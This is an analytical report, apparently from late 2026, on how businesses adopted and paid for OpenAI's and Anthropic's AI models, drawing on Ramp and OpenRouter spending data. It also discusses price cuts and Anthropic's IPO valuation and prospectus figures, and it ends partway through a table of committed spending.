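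Buyers could also run Astra at a lower effort setting. In the November tests, it scored 57 at the highest setting, taking 19 minutes per task, and 55 at the "high" setting, taking eight. Many businesses would accept the slightly lower score to get the work done in less than half the time.

Benchmarks are an imperfect guide to which model was stronger. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that even these successor models fell short of the standard Epoch AI expects of its own employees. A company choosing between Astra and Fable 5.1 in September would have learned more by testing both on a sample of its own work and comparing the results and costs.

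## Whether business customers moved to OpenAI

Businesses tried Astra quickly, but payment records from autumn 2026 show little sign that many of them left Anthropic for it. Among US firms on Ramp, OpenAI gained customers in September, Astra's first month on sale, and Anthropic gained a few too. In late October, Anthropic still received about 60% of those firms' spending on tokens. OpenAI overtook Anthropic on OpenRouter, but that market is far smaller and its users can switch models in minutes.

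### What Ramp and OpenRouter record

Ramp provides corporate cards and bill-payment software, so it can see which suppliers its customers pay. Its AI Index covers more than 85,000 US businesses. A firm that pays both OpenAI and Anthropic in a given month counts towards both companies' adoption shares, however little it spends.

*AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) notes that Ramp can miss free tools and anything a firm buys outside its platform, and that a payment doesn't prove anyone uses the product. *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (St. Louis Fed, 2026) notes that Ramp can also miss AI features built into other software. A company that buys Claude through Amazon's cloud, or OpenAI's models through Microsoft's, may appear only as a customer of Amazon or Microsoft.

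Ramp's customers are also more likely to pay for AI than the average American business: 55.9% of them did in September. The US Census Bureau's nationally representative survey found that 19.8% of businesses had used AI in the two weeks before answering, in the survey period that ended on 3 May. The questions and dates differ, but the gap is so wide that much of it probably comes from the many start-ups and technology firms among Ramp's customers.

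Adoption is also a poor guide to revenue. Fortune (2026) reported that the top 1% of spenders on Ramp, about 850 firms, account for about 80% of what businesses pay OpenAI and Anthropic. SaaStr's *The Top 1% of AI Spenders Stalled in Q3* (2026) calculates that a 100-person firm in this group spends about $957,000 a month on AI, roughly as much as 600 median firms of the same size. One such customer moving to OpenAI would affect revenue more than hundreds of low-spending firms signing up.

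Estimates for this small group are unstable. In early September, Ramp estimated that the top 1%'s median spending in August was $7,205 per employee. The figures it published a month later imply about $8,570 for the same month. Ramp had already raised its July estimate because some transactions reached its dataset late.

For individual models, Ramp uses a separate product that tracks customers' token use daily, so it can publish results within weeks of a launch. However, the firms using this product lean slightly more towards technology than the rest of the index, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis*.

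OpenRouter charges developers the price of the model they use plus a fee of 5% to 5.5%. Sacra's *OpenRouter pivoting to brokerage economics* put OpenRouter's revenue at $140 million a year, which implies that customers spend $2.5 billion to $2.8 billion a year on all the models it offers. OpenAI and Anthropic had a combined run rate of about $105 billion in the summer. Even if all spending on OpenRouter had gone to the two companies, it would have been less than 3% of their sales.

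### What Astra's 13% share meant

About two weeks after its launch, Astra had roughly 13% of business AI spending and Claude Fable about 8%. Reuters credited these figures to Ramp. A day later, *Astra两周抢走13%份额，Anthropic或提前发新模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, gave the same figures but credited them to OpenRouter. Ramp is more likely to be the source, because the figures describe spending by businesses and Ramp had been publishing spending by model since the summer. If so, they probably come from Ramp's smaller, more technical token sample.

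The comparison covers only two models, so it doesn't show which company sold more. In the hypothetical market below, Company A has the more popular flagship, but Company B earns far more because its cheaper models sell better. Other suppliers have the remaining 4%.

| Hypothetical share of all AI spending | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagship model | 13% | 8% |
| All its other models | 25% | 50% |
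| Company total | 38% | 58% |

Something very similar had happened in July, when OpenAI's flagship was still GPT-5.6 Sol. Businesses in Ramp's token sample spent about three-quarters as much on Anthropic's flagship, Fable 5, as on Sol, but about one and a half times as much on Anthropic's models overall as on OpenAI's. The comparison of totals follows from each flagship's share of spending on its company's models, which was 23% for Sol and 11.4% for Fable 5. For every $100 these businesses spent on OpenAI's models, $23 went to Sol. They therefore spent about $17 on Fable 5, which is 11.4% of about $150.

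Most of Anthropic's money came from models other than Fable 5. In Ramp's July breakdown of spending on Anthropic's models, which Willison reproduced, Opus 4.8 accounted for 28.0% and Fable 5 for 11.4%.

Fable's share of spending on both companies' models was about 7% in July, so the 8% in mid-September means it had probably held steady or grown a little. 机器之心 wrote that Fable had stalled at about 11%, which looks like Ramp's July figure. That figure covered spending on Anthropic's models only, so the 8% does not show a fall from 11%.

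Some of Astra's 13% presumably came from OpenAI's own customers. In Artificial Analysis's September tests, Astra cost about 60% more per task than Sol. A business that spent $10,000 a month on Sol and moved all that work to Astra might pay about $16,000. OpenAI's share of spending would rise even if Anthropic kept all its customers and revenue. The 13% also covers a period when many firms were trying Astra for the first time, and trials don't always lead to regular use.

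### OpenAI's lead on OpenRouter

In mid-September OpenAI passed Anthropic in weekly customer spending on OpenRouter, for the first time in more than two and a half years according to Reuters. The Russian site PlayGround.ru reported the same change in *GPT-6 Astra помогла OpenAI впервые за 2,5 года обойти Anthropic*. The spending figure covers everything the two companies sold on the platform, unlike the figures for Astra and Fable.

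The denominator appears to be spending on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models alone. A share above 50% means that customers spent more on OpenAI's models than on Anthropic's, but OpenAI could still have had a modest share of spending on the whole platform. Use of OpenRouter has spread across many models. The ten largest accounted for only 14% of usage in the third quarter, down from 55% in early 2025, according to a report in The Information cited by Rike and Buchanan (2026) in *AI to ROI News & Analysis*.

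The size of the lead is less certain. 机器之心 published charts from Peter Walker, OpenRouter's head of analytics, and put OpenAI at about 65% and Anthropic at about 35% in the first week of September. According to its caption, these are shares of tokens used. A token from a cheap model counts as much as one from Astra, so OpenAI's share of spending could be much smaller.

The date is also odd, because developers got Astra only in the days after 3 September. Either the caption's date is about a week too early, or many OpenRouter users had switched to OpenAI's cheaper models before they could buy Astra.

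Leads on OpenRouter can also disappear quickly, since developers can often switch models by changing a name in their software. In late November, after Google launched Gemini 4 Neon, Google's share of combined spending on its own and Anthropic's models rose by more than ten percentage points in a week, to 51.5%, according to Radar Digital's *Google surpasses Anthropic on OpenRouter for the first time in 2026* (2026). Among Ramp's customers, by contrast, Google had only 1.3% of the token volume on Ramp's dashboard at one point in the autumn, while Anthropic had 59.8%.

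OpenRouter is still a useful early sign of what developers prefer when they can easily switch suppliers, and in September they preferred OpenAI. Large companies take longer to switch and may never use OpenRouter at all.

### How many firms paid each company

Ramp's monthly adoption shares are the longest record of the competition between OpenAI and Anthropic, but they do not form one continuous series because Ramp changed its method after publishing the April figures. Ramp said it wanted to capture more of large customers' spending on the two companies. The table shows each month as Ramp first reported it, plus the April values that the revised method implies.

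| Month (2026) | Anthropic | OpenAI | Anthropic's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| March, old method | 30.6% | 35.2% | −4.6 |
| April, old method | 34.4% | 32.3% | 2.1 |
| April, implied by new method | 38.5% | 39.6% | −1.1 |
| May | 41.0% | 39.5% | 1.5 |
| June | 42.4% | 39.5% | 2.9 |
| July | 43.5% | 39.7% | 3.8 |
| August | 43.8% | 39.8% | 4.0 |
| September | 43.8% | 40.6% | 3.2 |
| October | 44.8% | 40.6% | 4.2 |

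Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* put Anthropic at 41% in May, up 2.5 points, and OpenAI at 39.5%, down 0.1 points. Those changes imply April values of 38.5% for Anthropic and 39.6% for OpenAI. Under the new method, Anthropic therefore first took the lead in May, not in April as widely reported.

The revision also means that flawed measurement may explain part of OpenAI's fall in April, the only month in which it seemed to lose many customers. Under the old method, its share fell by 2.9 points between March and April. The new method raised its April share by more than seven points and Anthropic's by about four, so Ramp had been missing many payments, especially to OpenAI.

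Some coverage also read too much into the April result. The Decoder's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in B2B adoption for the first time* opened by saying that Anthropic now sold more AI to businesses than OpenAI. The article later explained that the index tracks which companies pay but not how much they spend, so the index couldn't support that claim.

When Reuters published its report on 18 September, the newest adoption figures were for August. The September figures, released in October, were the first to cover Astra. OpenAI's share rose by 1.12 percentage points after barely moving for four months, and Anthropic's rose by 0.25. Across 85,000 firms, that is about 950 more customers for OpenAI and 200 more for Anthropic.

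Those increases don't quite match the August figures in the table because Ramp had revised August down to about 43.6% for Anthropic and 39.5% for OpenAI. The September figures stayed the same, apart from rounding. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reported that Anthropic rose 1.1 points to 44.8% in October while OpenAI stayed at 40.6%, which implies 43.7% and 40.6% for September.

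The timing suggests that Astra brought OpenAI new business customers, but both companies had also announced price cuts in August, which weakens that evidence. OpenAI then gained nothing in October, and Anthropic's lead grew to its widest in the series. Elon Musk's SpaceXAI grew fastest that month, rising 2.2 points to 6.3% of the firms on Ramp.

### Whether OpenAI was already gaining

Anthropic's adoption share rose 1.1 points in July and 0.34 in August, while OpenAI's rose 0.23 and 0.09. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* described Anthropic as widening its lead. The July and August figures contradict Kitson's report on 24 August, ten days before the Astra launch, that Ramp's data showed OpenAI regaining ground.

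OpenAI's summer growth must therefore have come mostly from customers it already had, or from customers outside Ramp. A news report that Willison quoted said OpenAI's annualised revenue had risen 35% so far in the third quarter. It credited the July launch of GPT-5.6 with reviving the company after a slow start to the year. Sol, the top model of that generation, accounted for a quarter of the OpenAI tokens in Ramp's July sample.

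This makes it harder to say what Astra changed. Some of the OpenAI spending that Reuters reported in September would probably have happened without Astra, because businesses were still expanding their use of Sol. Separating Astra's effect from Sol's continued growth would require weekly spending figures for each model, from the same group of firms, before and after 3 September.

### Leaving Anthropic or adding OpenAI

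In September, OpenAI's adoption share among businesses rose and Anthropic's did not fall. This looks much more like firms adding ChatGPT than replacing Claude with it, because a business that switches lowers Anthropic's share, while one that keeps Claude and adds ChatGPT only raises OpenAI's.

The published changes are net, though, so they could hide some departures. If 1,000 firms had stopped paying Anthropic in September and 1,200 others had started, Ramp would have reported the same small increase. A count of the firms that stopped paying Anthropic in September would settle this, but the monthly reports don't include one.

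Ramp's data show that many firms pay both companies. In September, 43.8% of firms on Ramp paid Anthropic and 40.6% paid OpenAI, which adds up to 84.4%, but only 55.9% paid for any AI. At least 28.5% must therefore have paid both. That is at least 65% of Anthropic's customers on Ramp and 70% of OpenAI's.

Using several suppliers is even more common among heavy users. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* looked at firms that also pay for model-serving platforms, which offer hundreds of models, including cheap open-weight ones. In June, 93.2% of these firms paid Anthropic, 85.8% paid OpenAI and 96.4% paid at least one of them, so 82.6% paid both despite having easy access to cheap alternatives. Median AI spending across the whole group was $248 per employee, about 23 times that of the median AI-buying business.

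Adoption shares don't capture all switching, because a firm that already pays both companies can move half its work from Claude to Astra without changing either share.

Kharazian also found that the heaviest spenders are much alike. Most are venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services. Firms this similar could well reach the same conclusion about a new model at about the same time. If a few hundred of them shifted their spending, it would hurt Anthropic badly but barely change the number of firms paying it.

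### How the money was divided

Spending shares can show such a shift, and on Ramp they changed little. Anthropic had about 60% of the two companies' combined token spending in July, based on Sol's and Fable's shares. In the week ending 23 October, it had 60.5% of all token spending, SaaStr reported. The July figure relies on three rounded numbers, so it could be off by a couple of points either way.

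Token spending on OpenAI's models grew faster in October, rising 2.1% from September, compared with 0.5% for Anthropic's. If Anthropic had 60% of their combined total in September, it had 59.6% in October. At that pace, OpenAI would need more than two years to match Anthropic's total.

Anthropic grew more slowly than OpenAI in October, so its share must have been slightly higher in September. If the late-October week was typical, Anthropic also had around 60% in September, when Astra was taking business and OpenAI was winning on OpenRouter. A brief surge to OpenAI in mid-September might still not show up in a monthly average.

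Shares of token volume moved more, with Anthropic rising from 56.1% to 59.8% and OpenAI falling from 40.2% to 37.2% between two readings of Ramp's dashboard in the autumn. OpenAI's average price per token also fell much further than Anthropic's. Multiplying volume by price suggests that Anthropic's share of the two companies' combined sales rose from about 56% to 68%. Anthropic was ahead in both readings, but a swing this large is a reason not to rely on any single week, including the one in October.

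New kinds of work may have mattered as much as existing projects. In October, engineering teams still accounted for 72% of the spending that Ramp could assign to a department, but the share from customer service and support had grown to 13.3%, from 0.8% in June. A company building its first support chatbot has no earlier AI model to replace, so if it chose OpenAI, Anthropic lost a possible sale but no existing revenue. Payment records don't include the contracts a supplier failed to win, so they can't show how often this happened.

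### The large companies missing from the data

The evidence is weakest for large corporations, the customers that some investors considered safest. Many of them don't use Ramp, and few would buy most of their AI through OpenRouter. Anthropic told investors that it had 6,000 customers spending at least $100,000 a year, according to the report that Willison quoted. It is hard to tell from Ramp's data how many of those customers were testing Astra.

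Some evidence comes from coding, where Anthropic was strongest. Bratton reported in July, in *Anthropic’s Claude Code Reigns Despite Rising Interest in Codex, Open-Source Models*, that Claude Code was proving hard to displace even as customers complained about its cost. This supports the investors who expected large companies to stay, but it describes the market before Astra.

Bratton also described how companies adopted Claude Code in large numbers between late 2025 and early 2026, often in place of GitHub Copilot and Cursor. Businesses had therefore changed their main coding tool within a few months when they thought another was clearly better. If a move from Claude Code to Codex began with Astra and took as long, much of it would have happened after Ramp's October figures.

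## Whether businesses would pay more for a stronger model

Businesses on Ramp spent most of their AI money in 2026 on OpenAI's and Anthropic's better models, but little of it on Anthropic's best, Claude Fable 5, which Ramp called the most capable model on the market. Astra came out at the same list price and sold much faster than Fable 5. Businesses seem to have been willing to pay for a stronger model as long as the cost of a finished task stayed reasonable.

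### Fable 5's slow start

Fable 5 made up 6% of the tokens that businesses on Ramp bought from Anthropic in July, its first full month on sale, and 11.4% of their spending on Anthropic's tokens. GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's flagship, made up 25% of the tokens they bought from OpenAI and 23% of the spending. Ramp thought Fable's true share was probably lower, because the sample leans towards technology firms.

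These percentages imply that a Fable token cost about twice as much as the average token from Anthropic's other models, and that a Sol token cost about 10% less than the average for OpenAI's other models. Anthropic's customers therefore had to pay more per token to use its best model, but OpenAI's customers did not.

Kharazian concluded that Fable had reached the upper limit of what businesses would spend. He argued that to sell a more expensive model, a developer would have to beat Fable 5 and keep competitors from coming close. Anthropic's own Claude Opus 5 made that harder. Woolf (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, noted that Opus 5, released on 24 July at half Fable's list price, beat Fable 5 on some published tests, though users' opinions of it were mixed.

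Anthropic's rules on customer data may also have put buyers off. The company kept everything customers sent to Fable 5, and the model's answers, for 30 days so that it could look for misuse spread across many requests. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* warned that this overrode existing contracts under which Anthropic stored nothing, and that customers could not opt out. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) says that banks, healthcare providers and law firms could not adopt the model because of their privacy obligations. Microsoft restricted its employees' use of Fable 5.

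The retention rule is probably a weaker explanation than price for the firms Ramp measured. Anthropic said on its support site that the change applied only to organisations that had set up zero data retention. Start-ups and technology firms are less likely to need zero data retention than banks or hospitals. Anthropic may have lost many sales to large regulated companies because of the rule, but few of those companies would appear in Ramp's figures.

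### What changed with Fable 5.1

Anthropic addressed both complaints on 1 September. Its *Made with Fable 5.1* announced that the price of text the model had already processed would fall from $1 to $0.25 per million tokens. The company estimated that this would cut a typical customer's bill by 25% and the bill for long agent jobs by up to 45%. Those estimates imply that such text made up about a third of a typical Fable 5 bill and 60% of the bill for the most repetitive jobs.

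Eligible customers could also use Fable 5.1 without Anthropic keeping their data. Anthropic was building a system that would permanently replace the old rule and store the monitoring data in the customer's own cloud account. OpenAI had announced a comparable system in August.

Fable's share of spending was about 7% in July and 8% in mid-September. If those shares are comparable, total spending was flat, and most users had moved to the new version, then usage rose by about 50%, because the same work cost 25% less. The new price and data policy may therefore have attracted a lot of extra work but added little revenue. Anthropic changed both on the same day, so it is impossible to tell which mattered more.

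### Falling prices and cheaper defaults

Ramp calculates an effective price by dividing what businesses spend on tokens by the number they buy. This price fell 41%, from $1.15 per million tokens in March to $0.68 in early September. It falls when a supplier cuts its prices, but also when customers switch to cheaper models.

Some companies that had made a standard model, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, the default for all their staff told Ramp that these models cost less and were still very capable. Frontier models' share of tokens fell from a peak of 53% in August to 45% in September. But it had been even lower at the start of July, so part of the fall may have been the end of a brief rush to try that month's new models.

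Anthropic charged more than OpenAI throughout. *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) reported effective prices of 90 cents for Anthropic and 48 cents for OpenAI in early September, down 22% and 38% since 1 August. That puts the 1 August prices at about $1.15 and 77 cents, so Anthropic's premium grew from around 50% to almost 90% in less than six weeks.

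Kharazian told Roytburg that Anthropic "probably has some pricing power" but that its advantage was shrinking as OpenAI won a growing share of tokens with lower prices. The wider premium is weak evidence that customers would pay more for Claude, because both companies' customers were paying less per token and OpenAI's price had fallen faster.

### How a minority of tokens can be most of the spending

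Frontier models took 69.5% of spending in October, up from 67.7%, according to Kharazian. That fits with their having less than half of the tokens, because each of those tokens costs more. Suppose businesses buy 100 million tokens at September's average price of $0.68 per million, and 45% of the tokens come from frontier models:

| | Tokens | Price per million | Spending | Share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
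| Frontier models | 45 million | $1.02 | $46 | 68% |
| Other models | 55 million | $0.40 | $22 | 32% |
| Total | 100 million | $0.68 | $68 | 100% |

The two prices in the table are the ones needed to match Ramp's figures. They imply that businesses paid about two and a half times as much for a frontier token as for any other. Both are far below list prices, presumably because agents repeatedly send a model the same text, which is billed at a discount.

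Businesses were paying for very good models, but mostly not for the most expensive ones. The 69.5% includes spending on Opus and Sol, which Ramp counts as frontier models and which cost half as much as Fable or less. In mid-September, Astra and Fable together received about 21% of spending, less than a third of the frontier models' share that month. Most of the rest of that share went to Opus and Sol, so the 69.5% doesn't necessarily contradict the idea that businesses had lost interest in better models.

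### Why Astra sold faster at the same price

Astra is the best evidence that businesses would buy at the top price. In mid-September it accounted for 13% of business AI spending, about a third of the roughly 40% that went to OpenAI. Fable 5, which had the same list prices, accounted for only 11.4% of spending with Anthropic after a month.

The list price alone therefore can't explain Fable 5's slow start. Astra needed far fewer tokens per task, so customers paid less for finished work. It also avoided Fable 5's early problems with export controls and usage credits. Any of these differences could have helped Astra, as could curiosity about a new model.

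Astra's buyers still paid more per task than they would have with Sol, which was already good enough for many jobs. Some businesses evidently thought the improvement was worth the extra cost, at least for a trial. It is less clear whether they kept paying, because Ramp's October update combined Astra with Opus, Fable and Sol.

Kharazian's explanation fits both launches. He told Roytburg that businesses were willing to pay high prices, but "prices are relative to the other products available on the market". In July, Fable 5 competed with Sol and Opus, which cost half as much. Astra also faced cheaper alternatives, but its closest equal, Fable 5.1, cost more than twice as much per task.

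### The customers who pay most of the bill

A new model's revenue depends mainly on the 1% of firms that account for about 80% of business spending on OpenAI and Anthropic. Their median spending per employee was slightly lower in September than in July, according to SaaStr, but Kharazian reported a 9% rise in October, to $10,200 a month. At that rate, a company with 100 employees would save about $400,000 a month by cutting this spending by 40%. Such a company has much more reason to compare models carefully than the median firm, which spends about $16 per employee.

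Anthropic's prospectus also shows how much a few customers matter to its revenue. Rijo reported that in the year to September, more than 11,900 customers brought in at least $100,000 each, more than 1,900 brought in over $1 million, and about 250 brought in over $10 million.

The investor Paul Kedrosky gave a much higher estimate of concentration, suggesting that eight companies might supply around 80% of Anthropic's revenue (葉, 2026, *Meta 削減 Anthropic AI 工具使用人數 轉向模組化自研架構*). Those companies would have paid an average of $1.7 billion each in the third quarter. Even Meta, one of the largest customers, was spending only about $340 million a quarter on Claude Code, so the estimate is probably wrong unless it counts cloud companies' sales of Claude to their own customers.

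### Meta and Microsoft

In October, The Information's *Meta and Microsoft Work to Wean Staff Off Anthropic’s Claude* reported that both companies were trying to reduce their employees' use of Claude. At Meta, the number of Claude Code users had fallen from about 60,000 earlier in the year to 30,000. IT之家's summary of the report, *消息称Meta和微软要求员工减少使用Claude，多用自家AI节省成本* (2026), mentioned two reasons besides cost. Meta had laid off about 10% of its workforce in the spring, and it was promoting its own tools, including MetaCode, which had more than 30,000 internal users.

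Even after half of its users had left, Meta paid more than $105 million for Claude Code in 28 days. That is about $3,500 per user, and a rate of nearly $1.4 billion a year. Kedrosky estimated that Meta supplied about 10% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue, which Sacra put at $4.585 billion. If the estimate is right, Meta paid roughly $460 million in 2025, and its annual rate of spending later roughly tripled.

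Anthropic had grown so much that Meta's spending on Claude Code was only about 2% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. Losing that spending would have hurt Anthropic, but much less than losing 10% of its revenue.

Microsoft had expected to spend at least $1 billion a year on Claude for its own staff, then cut the budget by more than a third, though it continued to sell Claude to its cloud customers. Both companies made cuts mainly because they wanted to spend less and had their own AI tools to promote. A stronger Claude model would not have removed those reasons, so a cheaper or more efficient one had a better chance of keeping their business.

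### The price cuts and what they cost

OpenAI and Anthropic reduced prices across their ranges between July and October. They did so in different ways, some by lowering the price per token and others by releasing a model that was cheaper to run:

| Model | Change | Effect for the customer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, 30 July | Input price cut from $1 to $0.20 per million tokens, output from $6 to $1.20 | 80% lower price per token |
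| Fable 5.1, 1 September | Price of already processed text cut by 75% | About 25% lower typical bill than with Fable 5 |
| Opus 5.5 | New model replacing Opus 5 | About 40% lower cost per task |
| Haiku 5.5, 7 October | New small model replacing Haiku 4.5 | About 75% lower average running cost |
| Sonnet 5.5, 7 October | Price of already processed text halved | About 20% lower cost for most agent work |

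The last two rows come from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5* (2026). SaaStr took the Opus figure from Anthropic's amended prospectus.

New model prices and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026), an account of the amended prospectus. SaaStr, citing the financial blog ZeroHedge, attributed the same amount to price cuts alone. If EconoTimes is right, the price cuts account for only part of that amount.

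The $600 million is about 3.5% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, and growth in use outweighed it many times over. But it accounts for about two-fifths of the slowdown in revenue growth, from $6.8 billion added in the second quarter to $5.4 billion in the third.

Large customers were also bargaining over discounts. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI*, relayed accounts from managers at three software firms that bought from both companies. Once a customer had used up the amount in its contract, Anthropic ended the discount, and the customer had to negotiate a new deal or pay more.

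By November, Anthropic was offering some large customers discounts of more than 30%, partly to get them to try products for people who don't write code. To get the best terms, customers had to prove that a set share of their AI budget went to Anthropic, according to *Anthropic Is Offering 30% Discounts to Win Bigger AI Budgets* (Faisal, 2026). Anthropic was evidently willing to charge less for a larger and more predictable share of spending.

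### Competition from open-weight models

Few businesses had replaced Claude or ChatGPT with open-weight models. In August, 3.6% of all firms on Ramp, or 6.4% of those paying for AI, used the platforms that offer open-weight models. Those platforms also sell closed models, so the share of firms using open-weight ones is probably lower. Businesses buying AI for the first time still chose the American companies, but the heaviest spenders were adding open-weight models to what they already used.

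Open-weight models can reduce OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue even if few customers switch to them, because the threat of switching can force the companies to cut prices. Woolf pointed to OpenAI's chart of quality against cost per task, on which Luna would have lost to the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro if OpenAI had not cut Luna's price by 80%.

Specialised models added to the pressure. In October, *AI spend is being pulled in two different directions* (Kharazian, 2026) reported that TypeSafe AI had gained a full percentage point of adoption within a month of releasing Jev, which needs few tokens for particular business tasks. Kharazian also expected customer-service teams, whose spending was growing fast, to prefer cheap, quick models. Image and video generation was raising spending, but mainly in marketing and advertising, where a better Claude coding model would have made little difference.

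### Which kind of launch made most sense

A stronger model that cost as much per task as Fable 5.1 would have been the riskiest choice. It could have brought in new revenue only if it did valuable work that Astra and Opus could not, or did the same work as them so much better that heavy users would accept the higher bill. Fable 5's first month gave Anthropic little reason to count on that.

A price cut would have appealed to more customers, but Anthropic would have paid for it. A more efficient model can give customers the same saving at less cost to the company. Suppose a customer pays $5 for a task that costs Anthropic $2 in computing, and that computing costs rise and fall with the number of tokens:

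| | Customer pays | Computing cost | Left for Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | $5.00 | $2.00 | $3.00 |
| Price per token cut by 40% | $3.00 | $2.00 | $1.00 |
| Model needs 40% fewer tokens | $3.00 | $1.20 | $1.80 |

In both cases, customers would need to run 67% more tasks to restore the original revenue. The more efficient model would leave Anthropic with 80 cents more per task, and the computing capacity it saved could serve other customers.

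The sales figures were therefore a reason to launch a model about as capable as Astra that needed far fewer tokens than Fable 5.1. Anthropic had already made some progress. It said Fable 5.1 at low or medium effort matched or beat Fable 5 at a much lower cost. TechSpot said Anthropic was betting that businesses would judge Fable by the cost of completing a difficult task. Astra was well ahead on that measure in September, so matching its efficiency would have given Anthropic's customers more reason to stay than a few extra benchmark points would.

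## Why a product launch mattered to the value of the listing

Banks and investors valued Anthropic mainly on the revenue they expected it to earn in 2028. A new model could therefore raise the IPO price only if it raised their forecasts for 2028 or later. By that method, a lead over OpenAI could be worth hundreds of billions of dollars if it lasted, but very little if it lasted only a few months. In August 2026 investors talked of a $2 trillion valuation. By mid-November Anthropic was asking for $1.4 trillion at most, after its growth slowed and technology shares slumped.

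### How banks set an IPO price

On 1 June, Anthropic sent a confidential draft of its prospectus to the US regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The SEC comments on such drafts, and companies revise them. A company must publish its prospectus at least 15 days before it starts marketing the shares. Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October, with the price and number of shares still blank on the cover (*Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026).

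The price range came 15 days later, on 10 November. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic sets IPO range valuing it at up to $1.4 trillion*, reported that the company was offering 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. Banks base such a range on their analysts' forecasts, the share prices of similar companies and private talks with large investors, and they can change it later. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO* (2026), Anthropic had circulated terms of 867 million shares at $70 to $80 just before the announcement, then told its bankers that those terms were inaccurate.

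The company's managers then present the business to investors in a series of meetings called a roadshow. Investors tell the banks how many shares they want and often the highest price they will pay. Suppose investors would buy 2 billion shares at $70, 1.2 billion at $78 and 600 million at $85. The banks could sell all 825 million at $78 but not at $85.

The company and its banks agree the final price after investors have placed their orders, usually the evening before trading starts. They often set it slightly below what the orders would support so that the shares rise on the first day. SpaceX sold its shares at $135 in June and they opened at $150, though they later fell below $135 for a time (Primack, 2026, *Anthropic files for its IPO*).

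News of a better model can affect the share price at any stage before it is set. If the news comes early, the banks' analysts can include the model in their forecasts, and customers have time to show whether they will pay for it. A launch during the roadshow may still lead investors to order more shares, but they would be relying on test scores because there would be hardly any sales yet.

At $78 a share, Anthropic would be worth up to $1.4 trillion, including shares that employees and others have a right to receive. That implies about 18 billion shares, so each extra dollar on the share price added about $18 billion to the valuation. It added less than $1 billion to the money raised, because Anthropic was offering the public less than 5% of the company.

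### What Anthropic could say about a new model

US securities rules restrict how a company promotes itself around an IPO, so that investors rely on the prospectus rather than publicity. Before the public filing, a company may announce that it plans an offering but can add very little. Anthropic published such a notice on 1 June under SEC Rule 135. The company said that it had submitted a draft, that it had not yet set the price or number of shares, and that the IPO would depend on market conditions.

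Once the prospectus is public, the company can promote the offering, but nothing it gives investors may conflict with the prospectus. Buyers can sue if the prospectus is misleading. Listed companies have some legal protection when an honest forecast turns out wrong, but that protection does not cover IPOs, so companies seldom include forecasts in a prospectus. Investors usually get forecasts from the banks' analysts instead.

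A company may still publish the factual product information it regularly gives its customers, as long as it doesn't use that information to sell shares. Anthropic could have published a new Claude model's price, features and test results, but it could not safely have told the public that the model would lift revenue by 20% or that it made the shares a good buy. If the SEC objects to such claims, it can make a company postpone its IPO.

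A launch was therefore one of the few kinds of good news Anthropic could announce freely that autumn. Large institutional investors could learn more, because the SEC lets companies talk to them privately before and after filing to gauge their interest.

A prospectus must include anything important enough to change an investor's decision. Anthropic added in its 10 November amendment that its annualised run rate had reached about $81 billion at the end of October, up from roughly $71 billion in late September. A model that greatly changed the company's prospects would also have had to be disclosed, which is a practical reason not to release one in the last days before pricing.

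### What the prospectus showed about profits

Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times the $1.16 billion of a year earlier. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reported that the company also had a net loss of $80.7 billion for the half-year. Almost all of the loss came from an accounting rule, so ABC News' *What to know before Anthropic goes public* (2026) was wrong to treat it as a measure of how much the company was spending.

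Anthropic had raised money by issuing convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. Suppose a company issues notes for $10 billion and its shares then double in value. The notes are then worth about $20 billion, and the company has to record the extra $10 billion as a loss, even though it has paid out no money. Anthropic's loss was so large because its value had risen quickly.

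In *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, Tully (2026) excluded that charge and several others, including pay in shares, to get an adjusted operating profit of $1.62 billion. Operations also brought in $3.93 billion in cash over the half-year, and Anthropic spent only $482 million of that on equipment and other long-lived assets.

The third-quarter results came in an amendment on 2 November. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, gave these figures, apart from the last row, which follows from the margins:

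| 2026 | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Revenue growth on the previous quarter | 144% | 47% |
| Operating expenses | $10.6 billion | $17.5 billion |
| Operating result | $974 million profit | $567 million loss |
| Adjusted operating margin | 19% | 15% |
| Adjusted operating profit | about $2.2 billion | about $2.6 billion |

Anthropic's return to an operating loss reflected $2 billion of non-cash charges for a programme that matches employees' donations to charity. Without them, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. The fall in its adjusted margin, which excludes those charges, is better evidence of a problem. Anthropic blamed the fall largely on computing capacity bought at short notice, which "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under its long contracts. Rijo put these short-term purchases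 at $5 billion, more than a quarter of all operating expenses.

Some of Anthropic's figures had been circulating for weeks before the prospectus came out. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Puts a $518 Billion Price Tag on AI Ambition* (2026), published on 29 September while the filing was still confidential, reported 2025 revenue of nearly $4.6 billion and an operating loss of more than $8 billion. Investors who knew only those figures would have missed that margins recovered in the second quarter and growth slowed in the third.

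### What Anthropic had promised to spend

The totals published for Anthropic's future spending rose quickly, partly because they covered different things:

| When the figure appeared | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Late September, from the confidential filing | $518 billion | Computing capacity over the next decade |
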